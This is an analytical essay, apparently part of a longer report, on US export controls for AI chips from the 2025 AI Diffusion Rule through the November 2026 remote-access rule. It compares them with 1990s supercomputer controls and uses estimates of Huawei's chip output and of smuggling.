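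The regulatory text, available as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), set the cap for each middle-group country at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Take Poland:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap was a total for all three years and counted only chips licensed from 2025 on. Once a country reached it, officials would deny further applications. Poland could import half as many chips if each one was twice as fast.

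The 1996 rule limited the speed of each machine but not the number a country could import. The AI Diffusion Rule kept a limit per item, which determined which chips counted, and added a cap on the total quantity a country could receive.

The cap was the same for India as for Iceland. It covered less than it seems, because buyers had several other ways to obtain chips:

| Provision | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
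|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| National operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

The results are so close to round numbers that officials probably began with a count of H100s and converted it into TPP.

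**Small orders.** A buyer outside the bottom group could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. This limit applied to a parent company and its subsidiaries together, across all sellers. The buyer had to certify that it was still below the limit, and the seller had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These orders did not count towards the country cap, which covered only licensed chips, so thirty unrelated buyers in one country could together have imported more in a year than the country's three-year cap.

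A company based in the top group could apply once to become a universal operator, which allowed it to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom group. It could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the top group, and at most 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's own cap.

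Companies based in the top or middle group could apply for permission to run data centres in one country at a time, as national operators. Their limit rose eightfold in two years. Middle-group companies also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that neither kind of operator's chips counted toward the country cap. In return, operators had to meet much stricter conditions than computer buyers faced under the 1996 exception. They had to report their chips twice a year, vet their staff, use server rooms without windows and show that they did not depend on Chinese AI chips. National operators also had to show how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

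### The control on model weights

A company that obtains a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Officials would generally deny applications for companies based outside the top group. A top-group company could store such weights in a middle-group country if the data centre met the security standards.

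This limit could move without a new rule. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the best published model on widely used tests. If a developer published a stronger model, less capable secret models would no longer be controlled. The government would not have had to forecast the market, as it did for computers in 1999 and 2002, but someone would have had to estimate how much computing it took to match the published model. A developer in doubt could ask the bureau to decide.

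The rule also covered rented computing power, since a company can train a model in a foreign data centre without importing a chip. Buyers that used the top group's exemption had to promise not to rent their chips to outside companies for training models above the limit. Authorised operators could still let such companies run models.

### Reasons and objections

The bureau argued that advanced AI could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits for health care and education if trusted companies ran the models under secure conditions. The bureau intended the rule to spread the technology on those terms, and it intended the three-year schedule to give companies some predictability.

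The top group excluded 17 of the 27 members of the European Union and 19 of the 32 members of NATO. Poland, which had moved to Tier 1 for computers in 1999, was in the middle group, as were Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. The cap for middle-group countries was also low compared with what China could buy. The 1.3 million H20s ordered by the three Chinese companies had a combined TPP of about 3.1 billion, four times Poland's allowance for three years. However, the H20 was too slow to count towards any cap.

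Under the rule, such countries could double their caps if their governments gave the United States assurances, and American operators could build there under separate limits. These provisions addressed the complaint about supply better than the one about status, because a Polish company that wanted a large data centre needed an agreement between governments, while a German one needed only to certify how it would use the chips.

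Commenters on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese and other foreign suppliers would fill any gap left by American companies. The bureau acknowledged in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and promised to monitor this. A cap on 120 more countries made the concern more pressing. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's best chip ran inference at about 60 percent of the H100's speed, and that the company might have parts for only about a million of them. If so, few middle-group buyers could have switched in 2025. But a cap lasting to 2027 gave them a reason to look for other suppliers, and the ban on Chinese chips for authorised operators would have forced some of them to choose between American and Chinese chips.

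In 2023 a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed, but it simplified the calculation. The AI Diffusion Rule took up 41 pages of the Federal Register. It required exporters to file a separate application, with a purchase order, for each capped country, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

The exception for small orders would have spared most universities and smaller companies this work, and large operators would have needed only one approval per country, or one covering all of them. The burden would have fallen mainly on buyers in between. Even with their paperwork in order, these buyers risked finding their country's cap already used up, because the rule did not specify how to divide it among applicants. A single data centre with 50,000 H100s could have used up Poland's whole allowance,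 leaving later applicants to rely on small orders or an authorised operator.

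## AI chip rules after the tiers were dropped, May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. Companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took 18 months, during which the old text stayed in the regulations and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. Meanwhile the government changed its policy towards China one chip at a time.

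### The H20 and the share of revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government did not change the published limits, which Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use.

The administration reversed itself in July and promised licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The payment would have been $2.4 billion on the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies had ordered by April.

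US officials argued that selling China a weaker chip, the H20, would keep its developers dependent on American technology. That is a reason to allow the sale, but it does not explain why Nvidia should pay 15 percent, since the payment would not reduce any danger the chip posed in Chinese hands. Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from buying the H20, so it was far from certain that sales would create the dependence US officials wanted.

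### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. The H200 matches the arithmetic speed of the H100 and has faster memory. Its TPP of 15,832 is 6.7 times that of the H20.

The rule carrying out the decision appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such applications if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip figures below are based on the manufacturers' specifications.

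| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is only 81 below the first limit, and the rule names it as an example, so officials probably chose the products before they set the limits. A chip qualified only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so manufacturers could not design new chips to fit the limits, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and the H20 under earlier rules.

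An applicant also had to certify several things:

- Exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory would test the chips in the United States before export, though it could test a sample from each batch.
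- The buyer would screen the people who used the chips remotely. The applicant had to list any remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The cap on shipments resembles Sandia's proposal of 2000 to tie export limits to domestic sales. It could still allow a great deal. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000, with a combined TPP of

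500,000 × 15,832 ≈ 7.9 billion

or ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland under its country cap. The cap would stop growing once American buyers moved on to newer chips. Meeting the conditions did not guarantee a licence either, and the bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chips shipped to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial, probably because officials wanted the trade to pass through American testing. The policy also treated Chinese companies more strictly abroad than at home. A company could apply for H200s for use in Shanghai with some hope of success, but officials would still presume denial if its subsidiary in Dubai applied.

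### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Some exporters doubted whether those subsidiaries needed a licence. The requirement dated from November 2023, but for the fastest chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When the bureau suspended enforcement of the worldwide requirement in May 2025, a company could reasonably ask whether the suspension also covered the older one.

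The Bureau of Industry and Security answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5), wherever the company itself was located. Data centres that had otherwise followed the rules could keep using their chips until further notice.

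### Renting chips instead of buying them

The guidance covered companies that acquired chips, but not a Chinese company that rented time on chips owned by someone else. The customer can send programs and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and get back a trained model without the chips moving or changing owner.

Export law did little to restrict this arrangement. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre could therefore legally rent chips to a customer in another country even if shipping the chips there required a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals for training the largest models.

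By 2026 the best-known case was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese firms. American officials suspected it of sending chips to China, a more serious matter. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company together with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

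The affair became a political crisis in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested the delay might have been meant to protect relations with China.

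### The rule of 19 November 2026

The government issued its new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, without advance notice. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

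The full text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", because a presidential order requires the new term. An "SI semiconductor" is what the bureau used to call an AI chip, and the term does not imply that a model surpasses human intelligence.

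**Data centres with Chinese customers.** An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, because the rule depends on where the customer or its parent company is based. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) instead describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. Officials decide applications case by case.

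"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or at several linked ones. In H100s, this is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP, for a total of 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A training run that takes two months on that many chips would take almost five and a half months on 757, the most that fit under the limit. The limit would therefore slow such a project considerably but not make it impossible.

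Because linked sites count together, an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. The CTP ratings of the 1990s had no such provision. Unlinked sites evidently count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and use them to answer its customers' questions. Running a finished model does not require the sites to exchange data, but training one large model across them would be much harder.

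The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The bureau considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. In the 1990s, American inspectors found it very difficult to establish what exported computers were running.

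The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

That threat reflects the rule's legal basis. The rule regulates the movement and use of chips, and Wiley concludes that it narrows but does not entirely overturn the bureau's old position on cloud computing. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has a reasonable case that it broke no rule.

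Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. No licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the exporter files reports.

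Factories that make advanced chips have to presume that a chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made in third countries.

The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing, and it continues to apply American controls worldwide to foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology.

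The first two controls can apply to the same sale, for example if a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company for training.

1. The chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer has no American parent, so the exporter needs a licence.
2. The 1,000 rented chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, which is above 12 million, so the exporter needs a licence for this reason too.
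3. If the operator belonged to an American company, the first reason would disappear but the second would remain. The same is true if the data centre were in Norway.
4. If the Chinese company used the chips only to recommend videos, the second reason would disappear but the first would remain.

### Are the tiers back?

With the AI Diffusion Rule gone, the treatment of the fastest chips once again depends on several lists of countries:

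| Destination or buyer | Rule since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Country Group D:5 and Macau, and companies with a parent there | Licence, generally denied; H200-class chips for users in China and Macau considered case by case |
| Other countries that the 2023 rule covered | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer's parent is American |
| Everywhere else | No licence, unless the chips will serve companies from the first group |

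This looks like a ranking of countries. All five newly listed countries were in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the bureau has in effect restored the licence requirement for part of that group. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and with "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". Losing status for poor enforcement would be much like dropping to a lower tier.

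The bureau instead presents the rule as a logical extension of existing controls, and there are good grounds for this view too. The licence requirement does not apply to most countries, and no country has a cap on how many chips it can import. Unlike the 1996 limit for computers, the performance limit for chips is the same for every country. The bureau also gives a single reason for listing the five, the risk of diversion, whereas the 1996 tiers were based on six criteria. The data-centre control depends on the customer's parent company, so it applies equally in Germany and Malaysia.

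On balance, the new system has tiers, but they matter less than those of 1996 or January 2025. The five-country list is closer to a watch list, added to a worldwide control on Chinese companies. It could grow into a broader system, because the commerce secretary can add countries without first creating a general ranking.

The exemption for companies with an American parent is harder to explain by the risk of diversion alone. An American company answers to American courts, but so does a Japanese or German company with large American interests, and it still needs a licence for a data centre in Johor. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 partner countries had shared the most favourable treatment with the United States.

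### The first blacklisting

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers subject to special restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

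Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" chips and that it will fight the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

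The case involves two allegations. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that it sent to Malaysia and may have gone on to another country. If the servers went to China, this was ordinary diversion, much like the Sun server that passed through Hong Kong in 1997. The New York Times also reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. If those chips stayed in Malaysia, this was remote access, which the bureau had for years treated as outside its rules. The November rule matters mainly for remote access, because diversion was already illegal.

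### Reactions in Malaysia, China and Congress

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Even before the rule appeared, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stopped. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reported that shares in one contractor, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent on 17 November. Projects that depend on Chinese demand are most at risk, while American operators' exemption gives them an advantage.

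The Malaysian government has largely cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply and asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats services to third parties. After the blacklisting, officials prepared to advise every data centre operator in Malaysia not to host or serve the seven companies, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). They also corrected the American list, which had placed the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia.

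On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions for American companies but would not agree to keep out investors from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as describing a condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia may go only to the United States. But the November rule restricts chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been referring to the wider trade negotiations between the two countries.

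China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule.

The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. It would give the government a firmer legal basis than the November rule, which can apply to a rental only through the chips involved. In mid-November, Tang also described several Senate proposals. One would require the Commerce Department to track AI chips, and another would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. A third would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China, which would go further than the 1998 Act, which left decisions on individual sales to the agencies.

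## What the supercomputer record predicts for AI chip rules

James Lewis worked on the computer rule of 1999 as a Commerce Department official, and he now cites the controls of the 1990s as a reason to expect the AI chip rules to fail. Lewis, in *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over selling that chip to China, makes three claims about the MTOPS limits:

- Buyers could get around them by combining slower chips that needed no licence.
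- Chips improved so steadily that officials constantly had to update the limits to match what buyers could get abroad.
- The restrictions gave China a further reason to build its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world by production.

He expects the AI chip rules to end the same way, with stronger Chinese competitors, citing examples from other industries. European firms learned to make satellite parts after the United States restricted exports of its own, and Turkey built a drone industry after Washington refused to sell it drones.

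The first two claims agree with the record of clusters and of five increases in the limits between 1999 and 2002. The third is harder to test because China had other reasons to want a chip industry, and Lewis does not estimate how much smaller that industry would be if American companies had sold there freely.

The dispute is about how much effect export controls have. Lewis accepts that they can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but he thinks the effect is too small to give the United States an advantage or to make up for the lost business.

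### Going out of date and achieving nothing

There is plenty of evidence that performance limits went out of date in the 1990s as ordinary products exceeded them, but very little about what the controls achieved. A control achieved nothing if the countries it targeted would have had the same machines, at the same time and price, without it.

A control can work even though officials keep raising the limit. Suppose chips become 36 percent faster each year and a control keeps a country three years behind. The best chip that country can get then runs at

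1 / 1.36³ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent of the speed of the best chip in the world. Each year officials release the chips that have become ordinary, and each year the country is still at 40 percent. The reverse is also possible. A limit can be perfectly up to date while smugglers carry chips past it.

Nobody measured the delay that the computer limits of the 1990s caused, but at least one estimate exists for CoCom, the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control effort. He calculated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. However, Mountain was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon found that the Soviets were catching up in military uses of integrated circuits faster than expected, because CoCom members enforced the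 rules weakly.

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that CoCom plausibly helped the West keep its lead, but that nobody can separate its effect from that of Soviet inefficiency. Galeev and Sastry judge it more favourably in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". But their own evidence supports the more cautious view. Soviet archives show that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer, so the Soviets caused some of the shortage themselves.

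Lind and Mastanduno expect the same kind of control to delay China less than it delayed the Soviet Union, because China is much better at using foreign technology. Even a control that succeeds in delaying a country can leave it strong enough to be a threat. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union was a dangerous military rival for decades although it trailed in technology.

### When a mainstream gaming card crosses the line

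Consumer products undermined the 1990s limits because manufacturers put the same processors into desktops and into the servers that worried officials. For this to happen again, ordinary graphics cards would have to exceed the TPP limit of 4,800 set in 2023 and be practical substitutes for data-centre chips.

The most expensive gaming cards have already passed it. The RTX 4090 did so in 2022. For its successor, the RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives 1,676 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That rate evidently includes the shortcut of skipping zeros, which the rule disregards and which doubles the advertised speed. Without it,

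TPP = (1,676 / 2) × 8 ≈ 6,700

A mainstream card is much slower. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5070, on sale since March 2025, reaches about 247 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without the shortcut, so

TPP = 247 × 8 = 1,976

The research group Epoch AI has found that the performance of machine-learning chips in 16-bit arithmetic grows by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. (The civilian computer limit for Tier 3 doubled every 15.5 months between 1996 and 2002.) If mainstream cards improve at this rate, they will reach the limit after

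ln(4,800 / 1,976) / ln(1.36) ≈ 0.888 / 0.307 ≈ 2.9 years

which is early 2028. At half the growth rate, 18 percent, it takes 5.4 years, until the middle of 2030. The table adds three other rates.

| Basis of the growth rate | Growth per year | Mainstream card reaches 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips' performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 49% | Mid-2027 |
| Machine-learning chips' performance | 36% | Early 2028 |
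| Half of that | 18% | Mid-2030 |
| Nvidia's top gaming card, 2022 to 2025 | 11% | 2033 |
| Nvidia's mainstream card, 2023 to 2025 | 3% | 2050s |

The 49 percent is Epoch AI's estimate after inflation, and applies here only if the card's real price stays the same. The last two rates come from comparing the RTX 5090 with the 4090, and the 5070 with the 4070. Each uses only one pair of products, so a good new design could easily change it. But both describe gaming cards, whereas the 36 and 49 percent come mainly from data-centre chips, whose buyers will pay for ever larger ones. Pocketmags' *Nvidia Blackwell RTX deep dive* also found that the models below the 5090 had improved far less than the 5090. A date in the 2030s is therefore more likely than 2028.

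When a mainstream card exceeds the limit, sellers will have to give the US government 25 days' notice of sales to China, unless officials have changed the rule by then. That would be a nuisance in a market of this size, as export controls were for Apple in 1999. But exceeding the limit would not make the card a substitute for a leading AI chip. Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 54,000, eleven times the limit, and gaming cards lack the fast links that let thousands of chips work together.

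Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, expected ordinary chips to reach the limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, he said that any fixed line drawn across an exponential trend "will eventually get crossed", and mentioned Apple's fastest desktop chips as a possible case. He thought officials should then decide whether to raise the line based on how dangerous AI at that level had turned out to be. Officials in 1999 instead looked mainly at how many computers at the limit were on sale.

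### Revising the limits and the measure

The export limits of the 1990s lagged behind the performance of ordinary computers because officials were trying to keep up with it, and the 1998 Act delayed some of the increases. AI chip limits would lag in the same way only if officials had the same aim and faced similar delays.

So far neither is true. The compulsory waits in the 1998 Act apply to whole computers, not to single chips. Officials replaced the first AI chip limits after 13 months, and the rule of November 2026 took effect three days after its release. Officials have also left the figure of 4,800 unchanged since 2022, because they want to restrict every faster chip, not only the rare ones. The limit therefore covers more products each year. Officials in the 1990s kept raising their limits to prevent this.

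Since 2022, policy reversals, such as the one over Nvidia's H20 in 2025, have caused more trouble than slow rule changes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around it. In 2000, computer makers could at least assume that the next rule change would raise the performance limit for exports.

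The United States also had to replace MTOPS, because computers with the same rating differed too much in what they could do. AI chips already differ in this way. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells two versions of its Ascend 950 with the same arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, one reads its memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second and the other at 4,000. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as either version in arithmetic, but only twice as fast as the second in reading memory. The size of China's disadvantage therefore depends on the measure and on the work the chip has to do.

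Officials dropped link speed from the test in 2023 and added memory speed for one class of exports in January 2026, so further changes are likely. They may not need to abandon total processing performance (TPP), because counting operations on shorter numbers does not inflate it. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 1,321 for the RTX 4090, an increase of 154 percent, but much of the difference comes from counting operations on 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. TPP multiplies the operations per second by the bit length, so it rises by only 27 percent, which Tom's Hardware considers the fair comparison.

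### Combining weaker chips when chips are scarce

In the 1990s, buyers could get around the rules by clustering weaker machines. Combining weaker chips is an even more obvious response to AI chip limits, because AI work normally runs on clusters. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 weaker chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's comparable product joins 72 chips.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, rate Huawei's 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5. If both systems use these chips, their totals are

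Huawei: 384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 H100s

Nvidia: 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100s

Huawei's system is faster on paper, but it uses more than five times as many chips. A buyer in 2000 could order as many personal computers as it could pay for. AI chips are scarce in China, because Huawei cannot make enough of them. These are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
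| Computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory of this type, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its manufacturing partner also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, because the United States restricts their sale to China. Epoch AI expects Chinese replacements will probably not be ready before 2030.

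The biggest difference between the computer market of the 1990s and the AI chip market is the number of companies that can supply the product. Intel, AMD, Motorola and others made processors fast enough to undermine the limits on computer exports, and firms all over the world assembled computers from them. Only a handful of companies can make leading AI chips, their memory or the machines that produce them, and most are in countries allied with the United States. Governments can therefore restrict the means of production as well as the finished chips, which they could hardly have done with personal computers.

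Restricted parts can also get past export controls when only a few companies make them. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's, and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest of this foreign stock in 2026. Huawei's output could be higher if it finds new sources, but Epoch AI calculates that even if it smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

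Some defenders of the controls go further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia will probably make more in 2027, but hardly eight times as much. The more modest argument is still strong, because Huawei can't expect anything close to even a thirteenfold increase in a year or two.

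The council also calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that those chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. The controls therefore appear to be limiting China's computing power.

### Data centres that satellites can see

Cottier and Bye studied one of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much power the buildings could use. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. In one image, the cooling tower fans left coloured blurs, which meant they were turning and the building was in use.

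They estimate 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 by early 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

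A buyer in the 1990s could put a controlled computer in an ordinary room, and American officials had to visit each one to know where it was. Large AI data centres are easier to find because builders clear land years in advance and cannot easily hide the cooling equipment. But satellite images do not show who uses the chips or who made them. Cottier and Bye's range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s is wide, and it rests on the assumption that Huawei filled its own building with its own chips. A Chinese building with similar cooling and foreign chips would look much the same from above.

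### Problems with a fixed need and problems without one

The computer limits lost their purpose one application at a time, as uncontrolled machines became fast enough for each. An AI developer has no comparable point at which it has enough. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If chips became 36 percent faster a year, the rest of the growth,

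2.5 / 1.36 ≈ 1.8-fold a year

came mostly from using more of them. The two estimates cover different samples, so the split is rough, but it suggests that the number of chips matters more than the speed of each. A country that can freely buy last year's chips still falls behind if it cannot get enough of them.

Chatham House objects that developers also improve AI through better algorithms, which need no extra hardware. It cites DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals despite the controls. The objection is sound if a government wants to keep rivals from having a model with a particular ability, such as designing a certain weapon. The computing power needed for that ability will fall each year until uncontrolled chips are enough, as happened with supercomputer controls in the 1990s. The objection is weaker if the aim is to stay ahead, because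 a developer with more chips can use the better algorithms too. American officials have given both aims for the AI chip rules, and the supercomputer record is a much better guide to the first.

The American lead in AI is so far small. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls. Another cause is that Chinese developers have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

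### Sellers, smugglers and renters

The 1996 rule relied on sellers to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. The AI chip rules largely avoid this problem for direct sales to China, because the fastest chips need a licence whoever the buyer is. But when a chip goes to a third country, sellers still have to judge whether the buyer will keep it there and who will use it.

The evidence suggests that sellers often got this wrong or did not look closely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power use of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, nearly nine times the power of the Huawei chips running at Horinger. The report also notes that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

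The factor of 75 is weak evidence on its own because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines. The 1.5-gigawatt total also depends on private data, so it is less certain than the existence of a large illegal trade.

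Galeev and Sastry see the same weakness in CoCom, which could not track goods after they left the factory, and they favour a registry of AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised places. Remote monitoring, an idea from 2000, could not show what a computer was calculating, but officials often need to know only where a smuggled chip is.

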